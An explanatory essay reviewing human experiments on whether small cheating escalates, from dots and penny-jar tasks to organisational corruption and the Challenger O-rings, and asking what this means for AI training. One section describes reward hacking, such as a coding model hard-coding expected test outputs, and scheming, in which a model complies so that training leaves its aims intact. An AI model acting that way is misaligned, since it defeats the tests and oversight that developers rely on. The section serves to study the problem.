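# Does small cheating lead to larger cheating? The human evidence and its bearing on AI training gaming

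## What the slippery-slope claim says and how cheating is measured

The slippery-slope effect, in the psychology of dishonesty, is the claim that committing a small transgression makes a larger one more likely later. If the claim is right, an employee who adds a few dollars to an expense report this month will find it easier to add a few hundred next year. *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small* (Ou, Sun and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Liu Bei, a third-century Chinese ruler whose will warned his descendants against even small evil deeds. Most experiments on the effect date from the past fifteen years or so. AI safety researchers also want to know whether a model that earns reward for small cheats during training will go on to game its training deliberately.

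Popular accounts often illustrate the effect with a remark by Bernard Madoff, the financier who pleaded guilty in 2009 to a multibillion-dollar fraud. It "starts out with you taking a little bit, maybe a few hundred", Madoff said, and soon "it snowballs into something big". HeraldNet's *Madoff secretary believes he's silent to protect others* reports that his secretary, Eleanor Squillari, recalled the remark for the magazine Vanity Fair. Madoff had made it years earlier about a client's secretary who had been arrested for embezzlement, not about himself. A press release from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of the University of North Carolina, instead presents it as Madoff's own description of the slope, given to Vanity Fair. Kirchner's *The Bernard Madoff Investment Scam* uses the remark to speculate that Madoff may have slid down the same slope.

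The slippery-slope claim combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first is that a person given the same chance to cheat many times will cheat more often or by larger amounts as time goes on. The second is that the small act causes the larger one, so the same person would have cheated less later if something had prevented the small act. The third and strongest is that large transgressions require small ones first, so people who face a large temptation without having committed smaller transgressions will refuse it.

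Cheating can grow over time without the early cheating causing the later cheating. People who cheat more in the fortieth round than in the first may have worked out that nobody checks. Even if small acts lead some people to larger ones, others may go straight to a large one, in which case small cheating isn't a necessary step. An employer who stamps out petty fraud prevents some serious fraud if the causal claim is true, but could hope to prevent nearly all of it only if the necessity claim is also true.

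Discussions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show how easily people assume the necessity claim without arguing for it. Participants gave another person what they believed were electric shocks, and the voltage rose in small steps. Ou and colleagues repeat a common suggestion that more people would have refused if the instructions had jumped from a weak shock to a lethal one. That may well be true, but the experiments cannot show it because the voltage always rose in steps.

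Two other accounts compete with the slippery slope. On the abrupt-onset view, people start cheating seriously when the opportunity is good enough, without first cheating in smaller ways. On the stable-disposition view, some people are persistently more willing to cheat than others, and this willingness explains both their small and large transgressions.

### Does the act change the person?

The stable-disposition view is hard to rule out because it predicts much of what the slippery slope predicts. Both predict that people who cheated a little last year will be over-represented among those who cheat a lot this year. The economist James Heckman described the general problem in 1981. People who have experienced an event may be more likely to experience it again for either of two reasons. The experience may have changed their preferences, prices or constraints, so that they now behave differently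 from otherwise identical people who didn't have it, which Heckman called true state dependence. Or people may differ in unmeasured ways that cause both the earlier event and the later one.

State dependence in cheating means that a past act itself changes the probability of the next one. Stable heterogeneity means that people differ lastingly in their readiness to cheat, so past and future acts correlate without one causing the other. Psychologists often measure this readiness with a questionnaire on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. State dependence and stable heterogeneity can each explain part of the correlation, so studies need to estimate how much is due to each. A related idea is path dependence, which means that meeting the same opportunities in a different order would lead a person to behave differently afterwards.

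Watching people over many rounds does not settle which of these is at work. Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, point out that a time trend alone cannot establish persistence. The experimenter has to change something from outside and see whether the effect outlasts the change. They do it by switching the stakes halfway through a game in which sellers can lie to buyers. Their model gives the lying rate in the second half as

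*y*₂ = *a* + (1 − *λ*)*b·h*₂ + *λb·h*₁

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are 1 if the stakes in that half are high and 0 if they are low, *a* is the lying rate under low stakes throughout, and *b* is the extra lying that high stakes produce. If *λ* is 0, only the present stakes matter. If *λ* is 1, only the past stakes do. This is a weaker thing than a slippery slope, because people could carry an old level of lying into a new situation without ever getting worse.

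The usual test for a slippery slope compares a gradual condition, in which the payoff or the chance to cheat grows in steps, with an abrupt condition, in which it appears at full size at once. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, participants did three rounds of puzzles and reported their own scores. In the gradual condition, each solved puzzle earned $0.25 in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. In the abrupt condition, solved puzzles earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 each in the third. The temptation in the last round was the same in both conditions, so more cheating there in the gradual condition counts as a slippery-slope effect.

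The design is good, but it randomises only the sequence of offers, and participants choose whether to commit the small act. Some people in the gradual arm will not cheat for 25 cents. People in the abrupt arm have just worked two rounds without pay, which may affect their effort or mood. A difference between the arms therefore shows that the sequence matters, but it takes a further argument to show that the earlier cheating was responsible. The abrupt arm also gives evidence on whether small cheating has to come first, since anyone who cheats heavily there does so at the first paid opportunity.

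Welsh and colleagues explain the slope by moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people justify acts they think are wrong to avoid blaming themselves. They may tell themselves that "no one got hurt" or "everyone does it." If an excuse works for a small act, the person can use it again for a slightly larger one.

### Measuring cheating that nobody watches

People cheat little when an experimenter watches them closely, so most studies let participants believe that nobody can catch them. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, review about fifteen years of this work and report that many people still don't tell the most profitable lie. The usual explanation is that they want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. The slippery-slope claim depends on this restraint, because people who cheated as much as possible from the start could not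 cheat more later. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues also warn that participants typically act alone with no prospect of punishment, while outside the laboratory the chance of being caught is rarely zero.

The simplest method is a private die roll. In the version that Shalvi and colleagues describe, participants roll a die under a paper cup and earn one dollar for each pip they report. If everyone in a large group reported honestly, each number would make up about 16.7% of the reports. If everyone lied for maximum gain, every report would be a six. Suppose 30% report a six and liars always say six. Then about 16% of the group would have said six whatever they rolled, since the other 84% roll sixes at the chance rate (0.16 + 0.84/6 = 0.30). The real calculation is harder because some people lie by only a pip or two.

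A single roll can't show whether a particular person lied, because someone who reports a six may have rolled one. But an honest person has about a one in 60 million chance of rolling ten sixes in a row, so a participant who reports them has almost certainly lied, though no one can tell on which rolls. This method is poorly suited to studying the start of a slippery slope, because the small, occasional lies expected there can't be distinguished from luck in one person's record.

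Self-scored puzzles can measure how much each person cheats. In the matrix task, which Mazar, Amir and Ariely introduced in 2008, participants get about 20 grids of numbers and a few minutes to find the pair in each grid that adds up to exactly 10, such as 4.81 and 5.19. They then report how many they solved and are paid accordingly. Some experimenters compare these reports with the scores of a second group whose work they check, which measures cheating only in the group as a whole. Others let participants believe the worksheets are gone, then match each sheet to its owner through a hidden mark and count how many more answers that person claimed than got right.

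Apparent cheating on the matrix task may be bad arithmetic. In *When Cheating is an Honest Mistake*, Heyman, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues (2020) gave the task to 268 economics students and analysed the results of 233. In the group that scored itself in the usual way, 40.0% claimed more than they had solved. The other group saw the correct solutions on a screen before reporting and could lie just as freely, but only 16.1% over-reported. About half of each group had circled at least one wrong pair, including 41 of the 46 people who over-reported in the usual condition. These mistakes don't cancel out, because wrongly thinking that a pair such as 5.82 and 4.28 adds up to 10 can only raise the number of solutions a student claims.

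Seeing the answers might also have discouraged some real cheats, by removing the excuse that they thought they were right. But students with clean worksheets rarely over-reported in either group (8.3% without the solutions and 13.6% with them, a difference well within chance), so honest error seems to be the larger part of the explanation. This is a particular problem for slippery-slope research, because most over-reporters in the study claimed only one or two puzzles too many, and those are the cases that would count as the first step toward larger cheating. Comparisons between gradual and abrupt arms are less affected, because honest mistakes should be about equally common in both if both groups try equally hard.

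One remedy is to include items that nobody can solve. *How often do you cheat?* (2024) uses a spot-the-difference test in which 40 of 80 picture pairs have no solution, but participants believe that the pairs only vary in difficulty. The test needs no language or mathematics, and a claim to have solved an impossible pair is hard to explain as an arithmetic mistake. Another remedy is to record the forbidden act directly. Ou and colleagues describe a mental arithmetic test in which the answer appears on the screen after a few seconds unless the participant presses the space bar, and the computer logs who let it appear. Participants can still forget to press it, but this should become rarer with practice.

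The dots task, by contrast, measures honest errors as well as cheating. In the first version used in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025), 20 dots appear for one second in a box divided by a diagonal line, and the participant names the side with more dots. Participants earn half a cent for answering left and five cents for answering right, whether or not the answer is correct. When the left side has more dots, an honest answer therefore earns four and a half cents less than a false one. Participants first do 100 trials without pay, which shows how often they misjudge the dots when they have no reason to lie. On trials with more dots on the left, they wrongly named the right side 8.7% of the time without pay and 51.3% of the time with pay.

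No single answer in this task proves a lie, but a hundred answers can reveal a bias. In a later experiment, Reeck and Ariely subtracted each participant's errors towards the poorly paid side from their errors towards the well-paid side. Carelessness produces both kinds of error, which roughly cancel, so the remainder measures bias in favour of profit. In a pre-test they cite, all 29 respondents took the task to be accurate judgement and rated going for the money as very dishonest. This is evidence against the objection that the payment scheme invites people to name the well-paid side as if that were the task.

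The same experiments supply the term continuous cheating, which means giving the profitable answer, true or not, without interruption up to the end of a repeated task. Reeck and Ariely require the run to cover the last 10% of the trials on which honesty costs money, and every trial in between. In their first experiment, that is only about five costly trials. An honest participant will almost never meet this standard by accident, but someone who cheats on a random 80% of costly trials could meet it up to a third of the time. The definition also doesn't require an honest start, so a count of continuous cheaters can include people who gave the profitable answer from the first trial as well as people who slid into cheating.

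The penny-jar task measures the size of a lie, which most of the other tasks do badly. Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot published a study using it in 2016, with 80 adults, according to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*. The participant sees a clear photograph of a glass jar holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advises a partner, who sees only a blurred picture, how much is in it. Depending on the condition, overstating the amount earns more money for both of them, for the adviser at the partner's expense, or for the partner at the adviser's expense. The experimenters also collect estimates under a rule that rewards accuracy. The difference between those estimates and the advice gives the size of each person's exaggeration, in pounds, on each trial.

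An adviser might misjudge a jar or drift towards higher guesses during the session. Changing who profits helps to separate drift from dishonesty, because a purely visual drift should appear whoever gains. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on a brain region involved in emotion, summarises the outcome as an escalation of self-serving dishonesty. This suggests that dishonesty grew, but not necessarily that the earlier lies caused the later ones, since everyone in the experiment had repeated chances to lie.

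### Reward hacking, training gaming and scheming

The debate about AI models requires distinguishing reward hacking, training gaming and scheming, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means that a model scores well by means its designers did not intend, whether or not it understands that it is doing so. For example, a coding model asked to repair a program might instead write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Training gaming means that the model understands it is in training and deliberately acts to obtain reward, which can include behaving well whenever good behaviour is rewarded. Scheming is training gaming done to protect or advance the model's own later aims, for example by complying so that training leaves those aims unchanged. The same printed answers could come from any of the three, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the output alone.

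People bring the human findings into this debate because in both cases a learner is rewarded for something small and improper, and later does something worse. On the path-dependent account, a model's eventual behaviour depends on the order in which earlier behaviours were rewarded, so developers who remove small exploits early also lower the risk of deliberate gaming. On the prior-driven account, gaming reflects tendencies the model had before any exploit was rewarded, and removing the exploits might do little more than hide a warning sign. Psychologists have used random assignment and repeated measurement to try to settle a similar choice, between state dependence and stable heterogeneity. Their participants, however, knew the rules they were breaking and cared what they thought of themselves, and most explanations of how people move from small to larger cheating rely on one or both of those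 facts.

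## Experiments in which cheating grew with repetition

Most of the experimental evidence that cheating escalates comes from three papers. Welsh and colleagues increased the temptation in steps, and their participants ended up cheating more than people who faced the full temptation at once. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, kept the incentives constant and found that lies still grew. Reeck and Ariely looked for the point at which people who cheat occasionally stop giving honest answers altogether.

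The papers suggest two mechanisms, which could operate at once. One is moral disengagement, in which people make excuses for their cheating. The other is emotional adaptation, in which the discomfort of lying may fade with repetition. If cheating grows mainly because people excuse it, it should matter that the steps are small, but if it grows mainly because the discomfort fades, repetition alone should be enough.

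### Raising the temptation in steps

*The Slippery-Slope Effect*, an Association for Psychological Science news summary of the puzzle experiment by Welsh and colleagues, reports that 73 college students took part. Besides the gradual and abrupt arms, a third arm paid $2.50 per solved puzzle in every round. Students checked their own work against an answer sheet, paid themselves from an envelope of cash and disposed of their papers, which carried a hidden code. Those in the gradual arm cheated at about double the rate of those in the other two.

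The abrupt arm had two unpaid rounds, which is one weakness of the basic comparison. The constant-pay arm addresses this because its students earned full pay in every round, and they also cheated about half as much as those in the gradual arm.

The constant-pay students had three chances to cheat at the full rate, while the others had one. If each chance simply made the next one harder to resist, the constant-pay students should have cheated at least as much as anyone. They didn't, so starting small seems to matter more than the number of chances. Perhaps a student who turns down $2.50 at the outset has decided to be honest, while a student offered 25 cents cheats without thinking much about it. With only about 24 students in each arm, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

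Welsh and colleagues ran four studies, and Reeck and Ariely later reanalysed two of them. In Study 3, 92 participants played 50 rounds of the dots task. The gradual arm offered more and more chances to cheat, while the abrupt arm offered them only in the last five rounds. Both arms faced the same temptations at the end, and people in the gradual arm again cheated more. The researchers varied how often people could cheat instead of how much they could gain, so the effect doesn't depend on the odd pay schedule of the puzzle experiment.

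Part of the difference may come from how long people had to learn how the task worked, rather than from a change in their morals. People in the gradual arm had much of the session to notice that false answers earned money and that nobody objected, while people in the abrupt arm had five rounds. With more time, some people in the abrupt arm might have cheated just as much.

To test the role of excuses, the researchers stopped the task just before the final five rounds and asked how far participants agreed with four statements. In paraphrase, these were:

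- Picking the side with fewer dots is fine if you had a good reason.
- It is fine as long as you tried.
- It is no big deal to pick the wrong side occasionally, given how grossly people misrepresent themselves.
- Nobody should hold people accountable for wrong answers when the dots disappear so quickly.

Gradual change increased agreement with such statements, and people who agreed more went on to cheat more. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the gradual sequence increased the final cheating by increasing moral disengagement.

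This conclusion depends on the excuses coming before the cheating, which the design does not guarantee. The researchers randomised the sequence of temptations, but participants in the gradual arm could already have cheated many times before they saw the questions. Someone who has given a lot of false answers has a motive to agree that false answers don't matter. An honest person who struggled with the task might also agree with two of the statements, the ones about trying and about the speed of the dots.

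Welsh and colleagues also tried to stop cheating from escalating by inducing a prevention focus, a state of mind in which people concentrate on avoiding bad outcomes. Participants completed words such as "secure", "vigilance" and "prevention", then wrote down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they planned to avoid it. This reduced cheating in the final period and weakened the slippery-slope effect, which suggests that escalation is far from inevitable. The mechanism is less clear, because people who have just been thinking about bad outcomes may simply worry more about getting caught.

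### Lies that grew while the incentives stayed the same

In the penny-jar experiment, the temptation did not rise. Participants believed that their partner, who was really an actor, knew nothing of the changing payment rules and expected both of them to earn more for accurate estimates. Each payment rule applied to a block of 60 trials. In *How the brain adapts to dishonesty*, Garrett (2017) illustrates the scoring with someone who judges a jar to hold £20 but advises £25, which counts as a lie of £5.

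In the first experiment, the 55 participants with usable data overstated the contents by an average of £12.84 when this paid both partners and £7.11 when it paid the adviser at the partner's expense. The average was close to zero when overstating paid the partner at the adviser's expense. People lied most when they could tell themselves that someone else benefited too, which fits the idea that excuses affect how much people lie.

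Garrett and colleagues fitted a trend line to each person's exaggerations over the block to see whether the lies grew. On average, they grew under both rules that rewarded the adviser for lying (p = 0.001 when the partner lost and p = 0.03 when the partner gained), but not under the rule that made lying costly. After averaging all 55 people's lies at each trial, the researchers found a correlation between trial number and size of lie of 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when the partner gained.

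Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because averaging over 55 people removes most of the noise in individual behaviour, so even a slight common tendency can produce a high correlation. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary on the paper, describes the increase as "small but gradual". Participants also ended up lying less than the task allowed, since they could enter figures up to £99 and their last pieces of advice were still far below that.

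The payment rules help rule out one alternative explanation, that people told bigger lies because they had grown used to their winnings and wanted more. The researchers told participants that the available reward would vary at random from trial to trial, that they would never see how much was available, and that one randomly chosen trial would determine their pay. A bigger lie than last time therefore did not reliably mean a bigger reward.

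A second experiment, with 25 usable participants, separated the liar's interests from the partner's more cleanly. A lie could benefit only the adviser in some blocks and only the partner in others, without changing the other person's pay. The first lies did not differ reliably in size between the two conditions, but only the self-serving lies grew. Some blocks rewarded advisers for understating the amount instead of overstating it, and self-serving lies grew in that direction too. This is good evidence against the possibility that people's guesses just drifted upwards during the session.

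Participants do not seem to have planned for their lies to grow. After the first experiment, 71% of those who gave a usable answer described overestimating as their strategy, and none described gradually increasing their overestimates. Garrett also reports that participants' accounts of how much they had lied on the last trial contained no significant error. Participants knew that they were lying and by roughly how much, so any escalation was not caused by a failure to notice the lies.

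The advisers may still have become less cautious. An adviser who profits from a lie has a reason to start modestly, in case the partner or the experimenter objects, and to go further when nothing happens. Advisers have less reason to go further when the lie helps only the partner. Declining caution could therefore explain why lies grew only when the liar gained, as could declining guilt. Garrett and colleagues told participants to expect no feedback, which weakens the caution explanation but does not rule it out.

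Lying also grew in a die-rolling task that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave to 76 students in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*. Over 20 rounds, lying became more common when one random round determined the pay, as in the penny-jar task, but it rose and then fell when every round counted. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* also reports a slight decline in lying in an experiment that paid for all correct trials. The growth that Garrett and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on their unusual payment method.

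The penny-jar results conflict mildly with those of the puzzle experiment. Repeated chances to lie under an unchanging payment rule were enough to make lies grow in the penny-jar task, but in the puzzle experiment, students with unchanging pay cheated much less than those whose pay rose in steps. The penny-jar task had 60 trials, while the puzzle task had three rounds. The tasks also differ in who controls the steps. An adviser in the penny-jar task can exaggerate by £3, then £4, then £6, creating a gradual sequence even though the payment rule never changes.

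### Does the discomfort wear off?

Garrett and colleagues explain the growth by emotional adaptation. People feel uneasy when they lie for their own benefit, and the unease limits how much they lie. Other research has found that responses to upsetting images weaken when people see them repeatedly. If unease about lying weakens in the same way, the next lie can be larger. Tali Sharot, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that people who evade taxes, for example, feel bad the first time, but the next time they feel less bad and so are less held back.

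The first step in this argument has some independent support. Garrett and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment by Schachter and Latané in which students took either a drug that dampens bodily arousal or a placebo before an exam. Students who took the drug and responded to it were twice as likely to cheat. The comparison is imperfect, because people who respond to a drug may differ from those who don't, but it suggests that arousal restrains cheating.

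For the second step, the researchers scanned 25 of their participants with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They used a database of 11,406 earlier studies to choose the brain areas most closely associated with emotion, which were mainly in the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

The researchers tested whether a lie of a given size, such as a £5 exaggeration, produced less activity near the end of a block than near the start. They accounted for size because larger lies might provoke a stronger response, which could hide a decline as the lies grew. Activity did decline for lies of the same size when the lie served the adviser at the partner's expense (p = 0.027), but not when it cost the adviser money. Activity in the region did not fall over time in general, which makes boredom or tiredness an unlikely explanation.

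A further analysis asked whether a drop in the signal came before an increase in lying. Let *B*ₜ be the brain signal on trial *t* and *D*ₜ the size of the lie in pounds. The drop in signal per pound of dishonesty since the previous trial is

*R*ₜ = *B*ₜ₋₁/*D*ₜ₋₁ − *B*ₜ/*D*ₜ

and the researchers used it to predict the change in the next lie:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R*ₜ

If adaptation drives escalation, *b*₁ should be positive, because a larger drop in the signal should lead to a larger increase in the next lie. On average it was positive for self-serving lies (p = 0.021) and not for self-harming ones. The researchers then repeated the analysis 1,000 times with each person's scans paired with someone else's behaviour, and more than 95% of these runs did not reproduce the pattern.

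This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but the current lie, *D*ₜ, appears on both sides of the equation, so a chance fluctuation in it changes both the predictor and the outcome. This overlap pushes *b*₁ down when the signal on that trial is positive. When the signal is negative, as it can be on single trials, the overlap pushes *b*₁ up and could create an apparent link where none exists. The mismatched runs would reveal this problem only if the researchers recalculated the signal per pound using the borrowed behaviour.

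The sample is also small, at 25 people. Experiments of this size miss many real effects, and the effects that pass the usual statistical threshold tend to look larger than they are. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that the result needed replication in a larger sample. He also wanted to examine the many other brain regions that help produce and regulate emotion. Garrett and colleagues checked three other regions afterwards. They found a weaker hint of adaptation in the anterior insula, which other researchers have linked to negative feelings, and none in the other two.

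Even a reliable drop in the amygdala signal would not show that guilt had faded, because the researchers did not measure guilt. They inferred an emotional response from activity in a region that responds to many kinds of emotional event, so a weaker signal could also mean less fear of detection or less sense of novelty. Engelmann and Fehr suggest measuring bodily arousal while people get used to lying, and asking them how they feel. They also propose giving people a drug that raises serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. This should dampen the amygdala's response, so if the theory is right, people who take the drug should get used to dishonesty more easily. This experiment would be a much stronger test than further scanning because it changes the supposed cause directly.

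Guilt may not always hold people back, either. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a review of what employees do after acting unethically for their employer's benefit, describes research in which employees who felt more guilt went on to commit more misconduct at work. The review suggests that people who fail to regulate such feelings may behave worse. The correlation could also arise because employees who had done worse things felt guiltier. Still, more discomfort went with more misconduct here, while the adaptation theory holds that discomfort restrains it.

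### From occasional to continuous cheating

Reeck and Ariely looked for unbroken runs of cheating to see whether people ever reach the point of cheating at every opportunity, a question that neither Welsh nor Garrett and their colleagues asked. Ariely also co-wrote the penny-jar paper, so these two lines of evidence are less independent than they may appear. This concern is separate from the questions about data integrity in this field.

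Their first experiment, which Ariely had outlined with Mazar and Amir in 2008, had 36 students, 19 of whom (52.8%) became continuous cheaters. Their runs of cheating began between the 3rd and 89th trials, on average around the 41st. Before those runs started, these students gave false answers on 29.3% of the trials where honesty cost money, compared with 23.2% for the students who never became continuous cheaters. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

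This result looks more like a slippery slope than any other in the paper, because the students who ended up cheating constantly had started out much like everyone else. But the definition slightly exaggerates the contrast. The trial just before a run must be one on which the student gave the less profitable answer, since otherwise the run would have begun earlier. People who cheat at a high but steady rate will therefore tend to look somewhat more honest before their final run than they were.

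The second experiment, with 78 students, had a different result. Only 15 of them (19.2%) became continuous cheaters, and before their runs they had already given false answers on 46.8% of the costly trials, against 17.8% for the others. The continuous cheaters did not start out as ordinary participants and gradually get worse. At least one run began on the first trial, and the statistics for the period before the runs appear to cover only nine of the 15. Presumably the other six gave profitable answers from the start or nearly so, and had no earlier honest phase.

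Students in Reeck and Ariely's first experiment also answered faster during their runs, taking an average of 0.39 seconds on a costly trial, compared with 0.66 seconds before the runs. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that the students had stopped deliberating and had morally disengaged. The speed does suggest that the students had stopped trying to judge the dots. But anyone who has decided to press the same key every time will answer faster, whether or not they feel guilty.

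In the third experiment, 40 participants saw their total earnings after each trial, and 39 saw how many times they had answered left and right. Continuous cheating occurred in 18 people in the first group (45.0%) and four in the second (10.3%). Reeck and Ariely conclude that making people's actions more visible to them prevents the transition.

Random assignment makes it likely that the display caused the difference, but the two displays differed in more than one way. Only one kept reminding people of the money, and the answer counts may have encouraged people to keep the two totals roughly even. Someone who cheated often but answered honestly now and then to balance the totals would not count as a continuous cheater. Reeck and Ariely's interpretation may be right, but the display could have broken up runs of cheating without reducing cheating as much as the percentages suggest.

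In a questionnaire after the third experiment, continuous cheaters rated their own behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs. They also judged a description of continuous cheating to be about as inappropriate as the others did. So they had not persuaded themselves that their behaviour was honest. However, they expected to feel less shame than the others did about taking a ream of paper from work, which Reeck and Ariely regard as a sign of moral disengagement. This was the only reliable difference on the questions about office supplies, and the continuous cheaters might have felt less shame even before the experiment.

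### The same pattern in older data

Reeck and Ariely also looked for continuous cheating in data from earlier experiments. This is a useful check because the researchers who collected the data were studying other questions. In Study 3 by Welsh and colleagues, 12 of the 46 people in the gradual arm (26.1%) became continuous cheaters, compared with three of 46 (6.5%) in the abrupt arm. Reeck and Ariely report the same findings for Study 4, which had 207 participants.

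They then tested whether moral disengagement accounted for the difference and found that it did in part, with an estimated indirect effect of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.22). The interval only just excludes zero, but the timing is a bigger problem. Welsh and colleagues asked about excuses just before the last five rounds. Every participant whom Reeck and Ariely classed as a continuous cheater had begun the run by round 42, some as early as round 1, so the questions came after the behaviour they were meant to help explain. A run may have begun before the cheating did, because some of the early answers may have been true as well as profitable, but the data can't show that the excuses came first.

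Cheating grew most clearly over time in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2014), in which 89 people played four paid rounds of the dots task. Before each round, they used a slot machine that the researchers had rigged so that some people always lost $2.50 and others always won $2.50. Reeck and Ariely counted the continuous cheaters in each round.

| Round | Always lost (47 people) | Always won (42 people) |
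|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 26.2% |

Among the losers, the number of continuous cheaters rose from 18 to 31. Their runs of profitable answers also began earlier, at about trial 36 on average in the first round and trial 3 in the last.

The losers also fell further behind over those rounds, from $2.50 down before the first to $10 down before the fourth, so they had a growing reason to feel cheated and to want the money back. Repetition without a grievance added few continuous cheaters. The winners had just as many chances to cheat, but the number of continuous cheaters among them rose only from eight to 11. Reeck and Ariely argue that unfair losses make moral disengagement easier. That fits the figures, but so does the simpler explanation that people cheat more as their losses mount.

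In Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of the 25 people whom Garrett and colleagues scanned, the pattern depended strongly on the payment rule. When lying paid the adviser at the partner's expense, 52% cheated continuously, compared with 72% when it paid both and 8% when it cost the adviser money. Everyone was tested under all three payment rules, so some people cheated continuously under one rule and not under another.

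Something similar happened in Reeck and Ariely's second experiment. After the first paid round, students could either keep the unequal payments of 5 cents and half a cent for the next round or switch to 2.5 cents for every answer, which removed any reason to lie. Under the unequal payments, a completely honest student would earn $3.20 and one who always gave the profitable answer could earn $5, compared with $2.50 after switching. Even so, 44 of the 78 students switched, including 68.1% of the fairly honest ones and 33.3% of the continuous cheaters. After switching, students showed no bias towards either side in their answers.

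These results show that continuous cheating can stop as soon as it no longer earns money. The earlier cheating may still have made people more willing to cheat, because even someone much more willing would have no reason to lie when lying earned nothing or cost money. A better test would remove the temptation for a while and then bring it back at its original size. The students who chose to keep the unequal payments came closest to this. They faced the same temptation again after a pause to make that choice, and their bias towards the profitable side rose by a further 11.1 percentage points on average. But because they chose to keep the temptation, they may have been the students who were most willing to cheat in the first place.

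## How small violations become routine in organisations

In the laboratory experiments, participants cheated alone and never had to tell a second lie to hide the first. In organisations, a violation can remain in the accounts, in a procedure or in what staff teach new colleagues. It can then lead to a larger violation even if nobody becomes less honest. Researchers have described several ways this happens, not all of which involve cheating.

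### How corruption outlasts the people who started it

In 2003, the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand published an influential model of the normalisation of corruption. They define corruption as the misuse of authority for the gain of a person, a unit or the whole organisation, and argue that institutionalisation, rationalisation and socialisation together make it normal. *Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas news release about the model, gives the example of a national pharmacy business that defrauded Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

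Someone at the pharmacy had discovered that Medicare wrongly refused 10% of claims and did not correct its errors. An official decided that the pharmacy would submit every tenth claim twice. For every 1,000 claims, the pharmacy would lose about 100 legitimate payments and submit 100 duplicates, so it would collect roughly what Medicare owed it.

Institutionalisation turns a decision like this into ordinary work. Ashforth and Anand write that a corrupt act is likely to recur once it has produced a good result and entered "organizational memory" (quoted on organism.earth). At the pharmacy, the duplication became a data-entry instruction and continued long after the official had left. The clerk who typed the duplicates did not know why, and because many people each did a small part of the work, none of them saw the whole fraud.

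The official rationalised the violation by reasoning that the pharmacy was taking only what it was due and protecting its shareholders from Medicare's mistakes. Anand says such an excuse doesn't need to convince outsiders as long as the group accepts it. This is close to moral disengagement, except that employees can adopt their colleagues' excuses instead of having to invent their own.

Corrupt groups draw newcomers into their practices through socialisation. They may recruit people who are already used to such practices. Experienced colleagues teach the others, treating the practices as normal and encouraging newcomers to attribute their doubts to naivety. Those who still resist first face remarks meant to bring them into line, and later insults or ostracism meant to make them leave. Ashforth and Anand argue that without socialisation, the corruption would end when the people who began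 it left.

The model explains the persistence of corruption better than its growth. The pharmacy went on duplicating one claim in ten, so the fraud persisted but did not escalate. For it to grow, somebody would have to treat the existing practice as a starting point and go further, for example by duplicating one claim in eight. New employees might do this quite easily, since they never knew the pharmacy without duplicates.

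A company could therefore become more corrupt over the years even if none of its employees did. Each generation of employees could start at a higher level of cheating than the last and stay there. The company could also recruit people who are comfortable with fraud and drive out those who aren't. In both cases, a researcher would see a slippery slope by following the company but not by following individual employees.

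Dishonesty can become normal in an organisation without starting small. Jenkins and Delbridge extended the model to an organisation whose employees accepted lying as an intrinsic part of the job. Lying had been central to the organisation's commercial success since it was founded, so employees learned to see it as normal without gradually becoming less honest.

### Drifting standards at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed to hold back hot gas. NASA had known for years about O-ring damage on earlier flights. The presidential commission on the accident suggested that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly taken a risk and broken safety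 rules.

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls that she chose the Challenger accident as an example of organisational misconduct but later abandoned that view. When she checked the most controversial of the alleged rule violations against NASA's written procedures, she found that the managers had followed the rules. For instance, after severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a project manager waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. Members of the commission that investigated the accident thought he had ignored the constraint, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception after an additional engineering review. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

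She found that the engineers had repeated the same five steps. They saw a sign of possible danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched the shuttle. If the flight succeeded, the damage they had accepted became a precedent for the next decision.

The sequence began in 1981, when engineers who had expected no O-ring damage in flight found some and judged it acceptable. They thought they had fixed the problem, and the next flight had no damage. One fix was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Tests also suggested that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. Each decision seemed correct and routine at the time, according to *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024), but over the years the engineers accepted more and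 more damage.

Suppose engineers will accept damage up to 10% worse than the worst they have already accepted. If they raise the limit by the full 10% ten times, it ends up about 2.6 times the original, although nobody has approved an increase of more than 10%. The real engineers did tests and calculations at every stage, so their standard did not drift this mechanically. But an engineer who compared each flight with the original design would have seen a much larger change than one who compared it with the previous flight.

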